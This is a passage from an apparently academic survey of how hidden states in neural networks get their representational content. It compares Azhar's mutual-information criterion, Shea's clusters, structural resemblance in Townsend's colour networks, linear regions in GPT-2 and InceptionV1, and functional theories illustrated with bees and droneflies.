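This answer works only when the disjunction covers all the inputs. If the network also receives cats, "dog or wolf" excludes them, and its contribution to a region can be positive and even larger than that of dogs alone. Only the restriction to one list of classes can then rule out the disjunction, so someone must say which list is the right one. The training labels are an obvious choice, because if a network learned to give different outputs for dogs and wolves, they are separate classes in its task.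 But the trainer chose those labels, and an opponent can ask why that choice should fix what the network's states mean, especially if the network has grouped its inputs in some other way.

### An objection from the confusion table

The following objection comes from neither Azhar nor Townsend. Engineers often summarize a classifier's performance in a confusion table, which shows how many members of each true class received each label. A decision region contains exactly the hidden activations that lead to one label, so the number of circles in the grey region equals the number of circles that the network labels x1. The other entries match in the same way, so the class-by-region table for a single hidden layer is identical to the confusion table.

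One can therefore apply the criterion without looking inside the network. Suppose that regions A and B in the earlier table of 100 photographs are decision regions. The table then shows only that the network labelled 50 photographs as dogs, 30 of them correctly, and 50 as wolves, 40 of them correctly. The mutual information of 0.125 bits is between the true class and the label. One could calculate it, and every contribution to it, from a list of the photographs' true classes and the network's labels.

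Two networks that give the same answers will therefore have decision regions with the same contents, no matter how many hidden units each has or how it arranges its activations.

The objection is more serious for networks with several hidden layers. At any layer, the activations that the remaining layers map to "dog" form a region, though it may have a complicated shape, since the remaining layers do more than draw one flat boundary. The same inputs land in this region at every layer, so the table is also the same. This is true even of raw pixels, where the set of images that the network classifies as dogs would represent dogs as well as any hidden region does. Azhar introduces his proposal as a way of localizing content in networks, a step towards understanding how the brain stores and processes information. The criterion does little to localize content if it gives the same result at every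 layer.

Using other classes does not remove the difficulty. One could count how many photographs with snow, and how many without, land in regions A and B. The result would no longer be a confusion table for the network's task, but one could still calculate it from the images and outputs alone.

### Vehicles and other ways of drawing regions

The best reply starts from the distinction between vehicle and content. A confusion table may be enough to show that something in the network represents dogs, but of the two, only the boundary equation specifies which activations do so. The equation also covers activations that no input has yet produced, and researchers can use it, but not the confusion table, to predict what will happen if they change an activation directly. In the network with weights 2 and 3, for example, the activation (0.1, 0) gives a weighted sum of 0.5, and the network assigns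 the input to x1. Lowering the first unit's value to −0.3 changes the sum to −0.3 and the classification to x2.

This part of the reply supports the choice of polytopes as vehicles, but not mutual information as the source of their content. The prediction comes entirely from the weights and would be just as accurate if the regions had no content.

A defender can add that the rule for assigning content works with any division of activation space into non-overlapping regions. When region A is divided into A1 and A2, as before, the rule gives these contributions for the three regions, in bits.

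| Region | Dogs | Wolves | Contribution of dogs | Contribution of wolves | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 25 | 5 | +0.265 | −0.092 | Dogs |
| A2 | 5 | 15 | −0.034 | +0.048 | Wolves |
| B | 10 | 40 | −0.100 | +0.166 | Wolves |

The network labels everything in A2 a dog, but A2 represents wolves. Of the 20 wolves that the network misclassifies, 15 are in A2, so the hidden layer represents them correctly and the output layer loses the distinction. The confusion table doesn't show this because it merges A1 and A2. With regions of this kind, the criterion can detect information that is in the hidden layer but not in the output.

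Recurrent networks, whose hidden activity feeds back into the network at the next step, give another reason to look beyond decision regions. Wiles and Ollila cite work from 1989 and 1990 that identifies regions of hidden space with the logical states of a finite state machine, a device whose next step depends on its current state and its input. For example, a machine that releases a drink after three coins has the same output after one coin as after two, because it is still waiting. The two states must still differ, because the next coin releases a drink only if two coins are already in. If a recurrent network learned this task, a table based on its current output would merge the two states, whereas a table based on regions for the states would keep them separate and could assign a different content to each.

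But with this freedom the criterion no longer gives each activation a single content. A point in A2 is also in A, so it represents a wolf as part of A2 and a dog as part of A. The criterion needs a further rule about which regions count as vehicles. Mutual information cannot provide this rule, because dividing a region never lowers the total mutual information and usually raises it. In the ten-input example, drawing a separate region around every point would raise the mutual information from 0.610 bits to the maximum of 1 bit. The region around the stray circle would then represent x2, and none of the ten inputs would activate a region with a false content. A region can misrepresent one of these inputs only if it includes members of more than one class.

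Something other than mutual information must therefore set the borders. Azhar takes them from the output layer, which gives each region a clear role in the network's decisions but also makes his table identical to the confusion table. A theorist who wants borders that do not depend on the output could instead draw a region wherever many activation points lie close together.

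## Clusters, structural resemblance and linear regions

A cluster is a group of activation points that lie close to one another and far from the rest. Shea (2007) proposed in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems* that clusters are the vehicles of content in neural networks. Other theorists hold that content depends on how points are arranged relative to one another. Researchers who study larger networks have tried a third geometric unit, the linear region.

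### Clusters and new inputs

Shea had worked out his theory in a doctoral thesis, *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (2003). The theory starts from the fact that many trained networks correctly classify inputs they have never received. Suppose a new photograph of a dog produces a point inside the cluster formed by the training photographs of dogs. The next layer will respond to this point much as it did to the others, because nearby points give similar weighted sums. This explains why the network responds to the new photograph as it did to the old ones, but not why that response is correct. Shea argues that explaining why it is correct requires mentioning a property that the new photograph shares with the old ones and that matters to the task, and this is the property the cluster represents.

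Failures need the same kind of explanation. Shea retells the case of an unpublished network that learned to pick out photographs of camouflaged tanks but failed badly on a new batch. The photographs with tanks had all been taken in the morning and the others in the afternoon, and the network had become sensitive to the difference in light.

On Shea's rule, a cluster represents the property that its inputs share, that distinguishes them from the inputs in other clusters, and that is relevant to the output classification. This property need not be one of the trained labels. For example, NETtalk, a 1987 network, learned to convert written text into individual speech sounds (phonemes), but its hidden layer also separated vowels from consonants.

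Azhar's rule gives an odd result here if the input classes are phonemes. Suppose that all the vowels, and nothing else, land in cluster r. Then p(x,r) equals p(x) for each vowel x, and its contribution is

C(x,r) = p(x) log₂ [ 1 / p(r) ]

This is largest for the most common vowel, so the cluster would represent that one vowel. It would represent "vowel" only if someone had supplied vowels and consonants as the classes beforehand. Shea's rule lets the investigator look for the shared property, but it must then limit what counts as a property. He excludes disjunctions such as "red or blue or green or yellow" because they do not figure in natural laws, and leaves the account of natural properties to metaphysics.

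Shea's theory also avoids the objection that Azhar's class-by-region table merely repeats the network's confusion table. What the hidden layer represents can differ from what the output represents, because a new input can land in the wrong hidden cluster and still receive the right label by luck, or land in the right cluster and receive the wrong label. The two are only partly independent, though, since Shea identifies clusters using correctly classified training inputs and derives their content from that of the outputs, which comes from the intentions of the person who trained the network.

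In practice, networks do not always form neat clusters. Townsend plotted the hidden activations of several small colour classifiers and found that the points crowded into the corners and along the edges of activation space, sometimes with little separation between neighbouring groups. Shea accepts that clusters may have vague borders and that there are several ways of finding them. A point between two clusters may then have no definite content.

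### Content from relative position

The philosopher Paul Churchland gives individual points their own contents. For each class he takes the average of its activation points, which he calls the prototype, and he holds that a point's content varies with its distance from the prototypes. In one of his examples, Cottrell's face-recognition network, male and female faces occupied different regions of activation space. On Churchland's account, a point midway between the two prototypes represents a face of ambiguous gender, and one point within the female region can represent a more typical female face than another. Shea and Azhar give a whole region a single content, so they cannot distinguish between points in the female region without dividing it.

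Churchland also holds that distances between prototypes reflect how similar the classes are. Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie develop this into a theory of structural resemblance. The theory requires a mapping from representational vehicles, such as activation patterns, to objects, under which at least some relations among the vehicles correspond to relations among the objects. Their example is a weather map, on which closely spaced isobars correspond to a steep pressure gradient. Activation patterns can resemble red objects in this way even though the patterns are not red.

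O'Brien (1998), in *Connectionism, Analogicity and Mental Content*, argued that the study of neural networks adds the vehicles of mental representation to the traditional focus on computational processes. If resemblance fixes content, a theory of networks has to cover the physical relations among the vehicles as well as what causes each one. Shea disagrees, because on his view two networks can have clusters with the same contents in quite different arrangements.

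### Comparing networks by distances

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore challenged Churchland to explain how two networks with different numbers of units and different weights could share any content. In reply, Churchland adopted Laakso and Cottrell's method, which compares the relative positions of activations within each network. The method records each network's hidden activations for the same n inputs and calculates the distance between every pair of points, giving n(n − 1)/2 distances per network. The correlation between the two networks' distances measures how similarly their points are arranged.

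In the following example, three networks receive the same red, orange and blue inputs.

| Pair | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and orange | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Orange and blue | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Red and blue | 5 | 10 | 1 |

Networks 1 and 2 have a correlation of 1, because doubling every distance leaves the arrangement unchanged. Networks 1 and 3 have a correlation of −0.85, because network 3 puts red next to blue. The method works for hidden layers of any size, and rotating or reflecting the space does not change the result.

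Laakso and Cottrell trained networks to sort reflectance spectra, which record how much light a surface reflects at each wavelength, into five colours. Networks with the same input encoding had correlations above 0.9 with one another. The correlation between inputs and hidden activations was only about 0.2, so the hidden layer had not just copied the arrangement of the inputs. When they varied the number of hidden units, the networks with at least three, the minimum for satisfactory performance, had correlations of about 0.9 with one another.

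These figures are easy to misread, because clustering alone can produce a high correlation. If two networks both place photographs of the same person 1 unit apart and photographs of different people 10 units apart, their lists of distances correlate perfectly, even though neither network places any two people closer together than any other two.

Townsend found what looks like this effect in networks that recognized faces. He trained 105 networks, with 5 to 25 hidden units, on each of two sets of photographs. When he compared the networks, the distances between all points had an average correlation of 0.83 for one set and 0.74 for the other. For distances between prototypes, the average was only 0.07 for both sets. The networks still correctly classified about 98 and 95 per cent of the photographs withheld from training. In networks with 80 hidden units, the correlations for distances between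 prototypes rose to 0.81 and 0.82. Networks can therefore develop a shared arrangement of classes, but they don't need one to classify new inputs accurately.

### Townsend's colour networks

Testing structural resemblance also requires comparing the networks with what they are supposed to represent. Townsend chose colour because the Munsell system, which describes human colour judgements, provides an independent ordering. His inputs were 627 reflectance spectra from Munsell colour chips, each measured at 61 wavelengths. He trained 120 networks to sort them into five hues, 120 to sort them into eight levels of lightness, and 105 to sort them into seven levels of saturation. None of the networks had more than 25 hidden units.

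The table gives his average accuracies and correlations. (For lightness, his text gives slightly higher accuracies, of 99.0 and 98.2 per cent.)

| Measure | Hue | Lightness | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all spectra | 99.9% | 98.4% | 89.5% |
| Accuracy on withheld spectra | 99.4% | 97.4% | 80.9% |
| Between networks, all points | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Between networks, prototypes | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
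| Between networks, points within a class | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Inputs and hidden layer, prototypes | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Hidden prototypes and Munsell ordering | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

For the last row, Townsend represented the hues as equally spaced points on a circle and used the numerical Munsell scales for lightness and saturation. The hidden prototypes matched these arrangements closely, although nobody had trained the networks to represent relations between classes. Training did affect the arrangement, since networks that sorted the same spectra by different properties had correlations of only 0.17 for hue and lightness, 0.33 for lightness and saturation, and 0.57 for hue and saturation. Townsend obtained similar results with a second set of 1,269 more finely measured spectra and ten hues.

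He concludes that structural resemblance explains these networks more fully than clusters or mutual information do. Theories that give each region a single content, regardless of its neighbours, leave out a consistent feature of the networks. He also takes the agreement within classes to suggest that the hidden layer encodes differences the output does not use.

The results show that the arrangement is consistent, but they are weaker evidence that it determines content, because some of the resemblance was already in the inputs. If the hidden prototypes for lightness correlate at 0.87 with the input prototypes and at 0.95 with the Munsell scale, then the input prototypes must correlate with the scale at 0.67 or more. A theory that bases content on resemblance alone would therefore give the raw spectra some of the same content. Mutual information has a similar problem, since the input always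 carries at least as much information about the class as the hidden layer does.

The test for five hues is also fairly coarse, because five equally spaced points on a circle have only two different distances between them, one for neighbours and one for non-neighbours. The correlation of 0.89 therefore shows mainly that neighbouring hues had closer prototypes.

Resemblance also doesn't determine which point represents which class. Reversing the labels on the lightness scale preserves the distances between levels, so distances alone can't show which end represents dark. The labels on the hue circle can be arranged in ten ways that preserve the distances, five rotations and their reflections. Townsend avoids the question by sorting the activation points into their known classes before he averages them.

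Less regular arrangements may do better. Townsend describes an experiment in which Raizada and Connolly tried every way of assigning eight labels to a person's patterns of brain activity, and chose the assignment that best matched the similarities in other people's brains. Across six people, they labelled 44 of 48 patterns correctly. But they were matching each brain to other brains, whose labels they already knew. Connecting the whole arrangement to things in the world still requires some other relation, such as causation or information.

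### Whether the design could have favoured mutual information

Townsend's experiments measured distances, which matter to structural resemblance but not to Azhar's criterion. He did not calculate mutual information for his networks. If he had done so for hue, Azhar's rule would very probably have given each decision region the expected hue, given the 99.9 per cent accuracy. A strong match with the Munsell ordering could support structural resemblance, but a weak match would have shown only that resemblance had failed, not that mutual information determines content.

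A better test would use networks on which the two accounts disagree, and the small face networks come close to meeting this condition. One of the two sets has eight photographs of each of ten people, so identifying the person requires log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. The networks trained on it classified 99.6 per cent of the photographs correctly. By Fano's inequality, which limits how much uncertainty a given error rate can leave, their decision regions had at least 3.27 bits of mutual information with the person's identity. Yet the arrangement of people varied almost at random from one network to another. If these networks represent the same people, as their similar performance suggests, the shared content cannot come from a shared arrangement of prototypes.

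Townsend suggests that the small networks may have lacked the capacity to encode further relations, or that separating the people may be the only structure that matters in such a limited task. If the second suggestion is right, then so is most of what Shea claims, because the arrangement of the clusters adds nothing to the explanation of how these networks classify.

The colour results still count against treating Azhar's criterion as a complete account of what a hidden layer encodes. The criterion assigns a hue to each region but does not capture the fact that the red region lies nearer to yellow than to green. Azhar himself suggests comparing the distances between the centres of polytopes when two networks have different numbers of hidden units. The consistency within classes is a problem only for the rule that every point in a decision region has the same single content, not for information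 as such, because one can calculate the information that positions within the red region carry about lightness.

### Linear regions and the polytope lens

Most of these networks had at most a few dozen hidden units. For much larger ones, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, proposed a unit based on how the network computes. Many modern networks use rectified linear units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each unit therefore has a border in activation space, with the unit on at one side and off at the other. Two units can divide a plane into four regions:

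| First unit | Second unit | Code |
|---|---|---|
| On | On | 11 |
| On | Off | 10 |
| Off | On | 01 |
| Off | Off | 00 |

Within each linear region, the network computes one affine function, which multiplies the activations by fixed weights and adds constants. Black and colleagues call these regions polytopes, but Azhar uses that word for decision regions. A decision region ends where the network's classification changes, while a linear region ends where any unit in the chosen layers switches on or off. One decision region can contain a vast number of linear regions.

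The proposal responds to problems with using single neurons or directions as units of analysis. Single neurons often respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, responded to both dog noses and metal poles. Directions in activation space can be better units, but their effect may depend on distance from the origin. When Black and colleagues scaled up a layer's activations for a picture of a cougar, the network classified it as a cheetah, although the direction had not changed. Within a linear region, the same units are always on. Neighbouring regions differ in whether one unit is on, so they usually transform their inputs in similar ways. The researchers therefore expected groups of nearby regions to have a single meaning.

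The researchers grouped activations from InceptionV1 and from GPT-2 small, an early language model, and judged that most of the clusters had one meaning. They also grouped the codes from GPT-2 small, measuring the distance between two codes by the number of digits that differ. One cluster from an early layer contained "http" and "https", and one from a later layer contained different expressions for groups of patients in medical trials. Codes omit the exact activation values, but each digit still restricts where the activation can lie. The evidence is fairly informal because the researchers judged the meanings by looking at examples. They also found directions that mostly kept a single meaning across many linear regions, which suggests that crossing a border between regions often changes little.

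The researchers also tested whether borders are denser between classes. For pairs of images, they divided the number of differences between the two codes by the distance between the two activations. In trained InceptionV1, this density was higher for images of different classes than for images of the same class. The difference was small but statistically clear, and it grew in later layers. They found no such pattern in an untrained network. They also predicted that, as an activation was scaled, its classification would change where it crossed dense borders. This was only partly correct, since many changes occurred far from the origin, where borders were sparse.

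One objection is that linear regions are too numerous and that most of their borders are noise. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of units, and the layer that Black and colleagues mapped in detail has an input space of 40,768 dimensions. Many borders may exist only because the network builds smooth functions from straight pieces. A network that approximated the curve y = x² with 100 line segments would have 100 linear regions, but the borders between them would mark no distinction in the task. One would expect the small difference in density between and within classes if only a minority of borders followed the classes.

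The number of regions also makes it hard to assign them content by mutual information, because most would receive no inputs and counts from the rest would be unreliable. Black and colleagues respond by studying groups of similar codes, but they say they are not sure the gains are worth the added complexity. Grouping makes the number manageable but requires a rule for which regions belong together, so the proposal faces the same question about borders as Shea's clusters do.

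### How information can shape distances

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal's 2025 theory of category learning connects the two sides of the dispute. In this theory, maximizing the information a network's activations carry about categories expands activation space near class boundaries.

Suppose a network receives four equally likely shades, whose probabilities of belonging to the class "red" are 1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0. If the hidden layer keeps all four distinguishable, it carries 0.766 bits of information about the class. Now suppose noise in the layer makes two neighbouring shades indistinguishable.

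| Shades confused | Information left (bits) | Loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.740 | 0.026 |
| Second and third | 0.500 | 0.266 |

Confusing the middle two shades, which lie on either side of the class boundary, loses about ten times as much information as confusing two shades that are both probably red. If the layer has limited room, it preserves more information by placing the middle two shades far apart and the others close together. Points on the same side of the boundary then form a cluster.

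On this theory, clusters and the distances between them may partly result from learning that maximizes information. This does not show that Azhar's criterion is correct, because the information being maximized is a property of the whole layer and does not determine which class a particular region represents. But the theory suggests a sharper test of structural resemblance than Townsend's. One could train networks on five hues, then show them evenly spaced shades from blue to green. If the hidden layer mirrors the Munsell ordering, the activations should also be evenly spaced, whereas the 2025 theory predicts a wider gap near the point where the classification changes.

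## The view that content depends on function

Informational theories define a state's content by its statistical relation to its causes. A functional theory adds the state's function, which depends on how the rest of the system uses the state and why evolution or training produced it. Artiga and Sebastián argue that informational theories need this addition, and that function might even replace information. They object that statistical dependence gives the wrong content in some cases of frequent error, favours causes close to the sense organs, cannot account for ambiguous or redundant states, and does not explain what makes a state a representation.

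### Bees and droneflies

The dronefly is a harmless insect that has evolved to look and fly like a honeybee, so predators that avoid bees tend to avoid it too. Suppose that a predator leaves an insect alone whenever it is in brain state R. In Artiga and Sebastián's example, bees and droneflies each trigger R with a probability of 0.6, and droneflies make up 0.6 of the population and bees 0.4. By Bayes' rule,

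P(bee|R) = (0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.4

The corresponding probability for a dronefly is 0.6. If R represents bees, it is wrong more often than it is right.

If these were the only two species, R would carry no information about which was present, because both trigger it equally often. The table below therefore adds 100 houseflies that never trigger it.

| Insect | Number | Trigger R | Share of R's activations | Pointwise information with R (bits) | Contribution (bits) |
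|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bees | 40 | 24 | 40% | 1 | 0.12 |
| Droneflies | 60 | 36 | 60% | 1 | 0.18 |
| Houseflies | 100 | 0 | 0% | −∞ | 0 |

Usher's rival-causes condition requires R to be more probable given a bee than given any rival. Neither bees nor droneflies meet the condition, because they are equally likely to trigger R. The rival-states condition compares R with the predator's other states. If the predator's only other state is attack, a bee is present in 40 per cent of the cases of R and 11 per cent of the cases of attack, and a dronefly is present in 60 and 17 per cent. Both insects meet this condition, but R represents neither because they fail the rival-causes condition.

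If bees triggered R slightly less often than droneflies, R would represent droneflies. Artiga and Sebastián give a reason to expect bees to trigger R less often. As mimics spread, predators benefit from risking attacks on insects that look like bees, and real bees may then evolve to look less typical.

They hold that the predator nevertheless represents bees, or something similar such as dangerous animals, because its behaviour would otherwise make no sense. Droneflies are harmless food, so a state that meant "dronefly" would give the predator no reason to avoid the insect.

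They also object that informational theories make content depend on how common things are, so that killing some bees could change what an animal's state represents. This objection applies to Azhar's rule, which selects the class with the largest contribution. In the table this is droneflies, only because they are more numerous. With 60 bees and 40 droneflies, R would represent bees under this rule. The objection does not apply to the rival-causes condition, because the share of bees that trigger R does not depend on how many bees there are.

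### Replies to the example

One reply is to accept the unwelcome result. Rupert seems to do so in a similar case, where females rely on a mental state to choose a mate but the state correlates better with males of another species. He suggests that the state may represent those other males. Artiga and Sebastián object that this makes it hard to explain the females' behaviour, or why they have the mechanism at all.

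Another reply is that R represents the appearance both insects share, something like "bee-looking thing". Artiga and Sebastián find this plausible only for animals with simple minds. People can think about bees, and could do so even if most of the insects they took for bees were droneflies. The reply explains the predator's caution, since some bee-looking things sting, but it means that the predator makes no mistake when it avoids a dronefly.

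An informational theorist could instead use two candidates, dangerous insects and harmless insects. Dangerous insects trigger R 60 per cent of the time and harmless ones 22.5 per cent (36 of 160), so R meets both of Usher's conditions for representing danger, as in his example of the nervous animal. What R represents on his account therefore depends on whether droneflies are a separate candidate or are grouped with the other harmless insects. The probabilities do not determine which grouping to use, and the obvious reason for grouping insects by danger is that danger matters to the predator.

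In *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, Sober, Shapiro and Roche defend a weaker requirement, that a belief and its content are positively correlated. This requirement allows beliefs to be false. They also identify circumstances in which natural selection leads organisms to form a belief with the content X rather than "X or Y". Selection can help to explain which beliefs an organism has without being part of the definition of content. But R is positively correlated with both bees and droneflies, so the correlation requirement does not determine which of them R represents.

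### Causes close to the sense organs

A dog affects a visual state by way of the retina, and the pattern on the retina usually predicts the state better than the dog does. Suppose that a dog produces retinal pattern s with a probability of 0.9, and that state R follows s 80 per cent of the time and other patterns 5 per cent of the time. If the dog affects R only through the retina, then

P(R|dog) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.725

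This is lower than P(R|s), which is 0.8. The probability for the dog is a weighted average of the probabilities for the patterns it can produce, so at least one pattern always has a probability at least as high as the dog's. The rival-causes condition therefore favours the retinal pattern. Artiga and Sebastián make the same objection about the fusiform face area, a brain region that researchers usually take to represent faces. Its activity will normally depend more on earlier activity in the thalamus than on faces.

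In *Can Informational Theories account for Metarepresentation?*, Sebastián and Artiga consider a reply based on perceptual constancy. A red object looks red in sunlight and lamplight, although the early visual responses differ. The later state may therefore be more closely connected with the object than with any one early response. They answer that the disjunction of all the early responses still predicts the later state at least as well as the object does.

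One could exclude disjunctions, but the rule that best explains the appeal of constancy has trouble with them. *Disjunction and distality* (Roche and Sober, 2019) examines eight basic theories that determine content from probabilities and causes alone, along with 240 hybrids. It asks whether each theory can select "dog" over "dog or fox", and the dog over nearer and more distant causes. The table shows the results for two of the basic theories.

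| Content of state R | Can exclude the disjunction | Can exclude nearer and more distant causes |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever makes R most probable: highest P(R\|S) | Yes | No |
| Whatever R makes most probable: highest P(S\|R) | No | Yes |

The rule in the lower row fails on disjunctions because "dog or fox" is never less probable than "dog". None of the theories, including the hybrids, passed both parts of the test, even though a theory could pass each part by giving the right answer for just one probability distribution. Roche and Sober argue that replacing these rules with a correlation coefficient or mutual information does not help, though they see some promise in another response.

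Eliasmith excludes causes inside the nervous system by ruling out anything that falls under the same computational description as the state. Sebastián and Artiga object that, on some views, one cannot identify a computation without already knowing what its states represent, which makes the definition circular. The exclusion would also prevent brain states from representing other brain states, which they do seem to do, for example when people think about what they are seeing.

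Azhar's criterion avoids these results because its candidate contents are input classes, such as dogs and wolves, not patterns of pixels or earlier activations. It gives a hidden region the content "dog" because someone has already decided that the content lies at the level of animals.

### Ambiguous and redundant states

Some states seem to represent more than one thing. Metamers are colours that produce the same response in the eye's three types of cone despite having different mixtures of wavelengths. Suppose metamers C1 and C2 trigger a visual state with probabilities of 0.80 and 0.79. Under the rival-causes condition, the state's content is C1, but Artiga and Sebastián think it should be "C1 or C2".

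Rupert allows a disjunctive content when two kinds have roughly equal success rates and all others have much lower ones. This rule gives the intended result for the metamers, but it also gives the predator's state the content "bee or dronefly", so avoiding a dronefly is no longer an error. Artiga and Sebastián conclude that probabilities cannot distinguish an ambiguous state from one that is regularly wrong.

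Usher's rival-states condition has difficulty with redundancy. Vision and hearing may both track the path of a moving object, but the condition's strict inequality allows at most one of the two states to represent it. Azhar's rule allows redundancy but has difficulty with ambiguity, because it assigns each region only one class. If a region responded to both dog noses and metal poles, as one neuron in InceptionV1 did, the rule would leave one of them out.

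### What makes a state a representation

Even a perfect rule for choosing between "dog" and "wolf" would not explain why a state represents anything. Artiga and Sebastián call this the metasemantic question. They argue that information cannot explain this, because anything with causes carries information about them. A puddle carries information about recent rain, but most people would not say it represents rain.

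Suppose a network has a hidden unit whose value is positive for every dog and negative for every wolf, but whose outgoing weights are all zero. If we divide activation space where the unit's value changes sign, each of the two regions carries complete information about the class. Azhar's rule therefore assigns one region the content "dog" and the other "wolf". But no later unit can respond to the difference, so a functional theorist can deny that these regions represent anything for the network.

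Artiga and Sebastián claim only that a theory needs something besides information to distinguish representations from other informative states. Some philosophers are stricter, such as Ramsey, who holds that a state that merely detects a cause is not a representation. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa discuss his view in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation* and defend scientists' broader use of the term, arguing that nobody yet knows which properties will matter in explanations of cognition.

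### Function as a source of content

On the standard account of biological function, a trait's function is the effect for which selection favoured it. State R's function therefore depends on how it helped the predator's ancestors. Suppose the predator loses 10 units of energy when it eats a bee, because of the sting, and gains 1 when it eats a dronefly. Using the table's numbers, avoiding 24 bees saves 240 units and avoiding 36 droneflies forgoes 36. R gives the predator a net benefit of 204 units, even though most of its activations are false alarms. All of the benefit comes from avoiding bees, so a functional theorist can say that R represents bees, or danger, however many droneflies there are.

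Function could also help with the other objections. A state may depend more on the retina than on dogs but still have the function of indicating dogs, because responding to dogs helped the animal survive. Two states can have the same function, which allows for redundancy. A state that nothing uses has no such function, so it need not be a representation.

If content depends on function, information may do little to determine it, which is a drawback for informational theories. Sebastián and Artiga point out that adding the word "function" does not by itself settle whether a state has the function of indicating an external object or another brain state. A more detailed account of function might settle this, but then it may not matter which of the two the state depends on more. Heemskerk's maxMI still uses mutual information to choose among the candidates that function allows. But if function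 limits the predator's candidates to dangerous insects, it excludes droneflies before mutual information is used.

Function does not always give a single answer about what a state represents either. A frog snaps at dark moving dots, most of which are flies. Usher reviews the difficulty of deciding whether evolution selected the frog's visual state for detecting flies or for detecting dots. Some philosophers reply that selection favours the property that causally contributes to survival, and that the frog is fed by flies rather than dots. But flies feed the frog only because they are nutritious, so by the same reasoning the state should represent nutrients.

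Functional theorists have tried to use perceptual constancy to explain why a sensory state represents a distant object rather than a nearer cause. Schulte proposed in 2018 that a sensory state represents a distant object only if it is produced by a constancy mechanism and meets two further conditions. *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* objects that the core of this proposal narrows an earlier idea of Dretske's without argument, and that the condition meant to exclude disjunctive contents is ad hoc.

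Usher also objects to making content depend on history. On the historical view, a creature that formed by chance in a swamp and was physically identical to a living person would have no beliefs, because it would have no evolutionary past. Usher holds that the creature would mean the same as we do by "water" if it could identify water as well as we can. Similarly, if a random number generator happened to produce the same weights as a trained classifier, the two networks would behave identically, but a purely historical theory would assign them different contents, while a theory based on current use would assign them the same contents.

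### Function in a trained classifier

Usher's most serious objection to evolutionary theories is that they have not explained the content of learned concepts, such as "football". This is less of a problem for a classifier, because training provides a history of learning. A common training objective measures the error on each input as

loss = −log₂ q(correct class)

where q is the probability that the network assigns to a class. Suppose that the network gives every photograph in region A a probability of 0.8 of being a dog and 0.2 of being a wolf. The loss is 0.32 bits for a dog and 2.32 bits for a wolf. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total loss, so it pushes against outputs of "dog" for wolves much more strongly than it pushes against them for dogs. The objective thus supplies a standard by which the wolves in region A are errors.

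The later layers determine how the network uses region A. If they turn activations in A into the output "dog", and training favoured this because it reduced the loss on dogs, a functional theorist can say that A represents dogs, even if A has more mutual information with something else.

Suppose a classifier warns people with allergies about bees, and missing a bee is ten times as bad as a false warning. If an insect has a probability p of being a bee, the expected harm is 10p without a warning and 1 − p with one, so the network should warn whenever p is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. If the 24 bees and 36 droneflies that triggered R all look alike, it should warn about all 60. Azhar's rule gives the warning region the content "dronefly" if the classes are the three species. But if they are "bee" and "not a bee", the contributions are +0.12 and −0.07 bits, and the content is "bee". The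 task provides a reason to use the two-class list, so function can affect content even when mutual information determines which class on the list is the content.

But the training objective may not distinguish between two properties that always occur together. In Shea's example of the camouflaged tanks, detecting tanks and detecting morning light would have reduced the loss equally on the training photographs. One theorist may say that the network's state represented tanks, because that is what the trainer rewarded, and that it misrepresented the new photographs. Another may say that the state correctly represented the light, because that is what the network responded to. The same problem arises in deciding whether the frog's state represents flies or dots.

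The objective also scores only the final output, so the function of an earlier region must come from what later layers do with it. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) study such questions using causal abstraction, which relates a simpler description of a computation to the causal structure of the network. They argue that representation and computation are best studied together with generalization and prediction.

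Researchers also disagree about whether content that comes from training belongs to the network or only to the people who trained it. Sprevak and Fallon, in *Intro to the Symposium*, summarize two opposing approaches. Millière and Coelho Mollo argue that large language models have contents that do not depend on outside interpreters. Poth and Schuster argue that the concept of representation in AI differs fundamentally from the one in cognitive science, including in how it treats content, misrepresentation and use.

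### Current criteria in neuroscience

In their 2026 perspective in *Nature Reviews Neuroscience*, Pohl and colleagues consider both the information a neural response carries and how that information is used. They add invariance and functionality to sensitivity and specificity, the two ratios calculated earlier for the dogs and wolves. Researchers cite all four as evidence that a neural response represents a feature of the environment. In the table, X is the feature, R is the response and N is any other feature.

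| Criterion | What it concerns | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of the uncertainty about X that R removes | I(X;R) / H(X) |
| Specificity | Share of the variation in R that X explains | I(X;R) / H(R) |
| Invariance | Independence of R from N once X is known | 1 − I(N;R\|X) / H(R\|X) |
| Functionality | Use of R by later processes | Causal evidence, ideally from changing R directly |

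The earlier table of dogs and wolves illustrates invariance. Suppose every photograph in region B shows snow and none in region A does. The regions remove 13 per cent of the uncertainty about the animal, but their invariance to snow is 0, because snow determines the region even when we know the animal. If half the photographs in each cell of the table showed snow, sensitivity would be the same but invariance would be 1.

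None of these measures has to reach its maximum. Someone who knows little about trees may often mistake other species for beeches, so their representation is not very sensitive to species, but it may still be more sensitive to species than to any other feature. Researchers also disagree about particular cases. For example, some parietal neurons respond to the number of items in view, but their preferred number can vary with the size of the items, which raises doubts about whether they represent number specifically.

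Showing that a response is functional requires causal evidence, because a response can carry information that nothing uses. For instance, activity that spills over into a neighbouring brain area may correlate with both the stimulus and the behaviour without affecting the behaviour. Pohl and colleagues therefore give special weight to direct interventions. When researchers stimulated hippocampal cells that normally respond to a particular place, the rat behaved as if it were there. In an artificial network, the equivalent is to change an activation and observe the output.

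Pohl and colleagues intend their framework to organize research, not to define representation. Sprevak and Fallon report two criticisms of it. Krakauer and Ramsey argue that calling a state a causal mediator between stimulus and behaviour often explains as much as calling it a representation. They want stronger evidence of representation, such as how higher-level operations use the state. Aizawa argues that researchers can also infer representations as the best explanation of behaviour, without measuring how neural activity varies with a stimulus.

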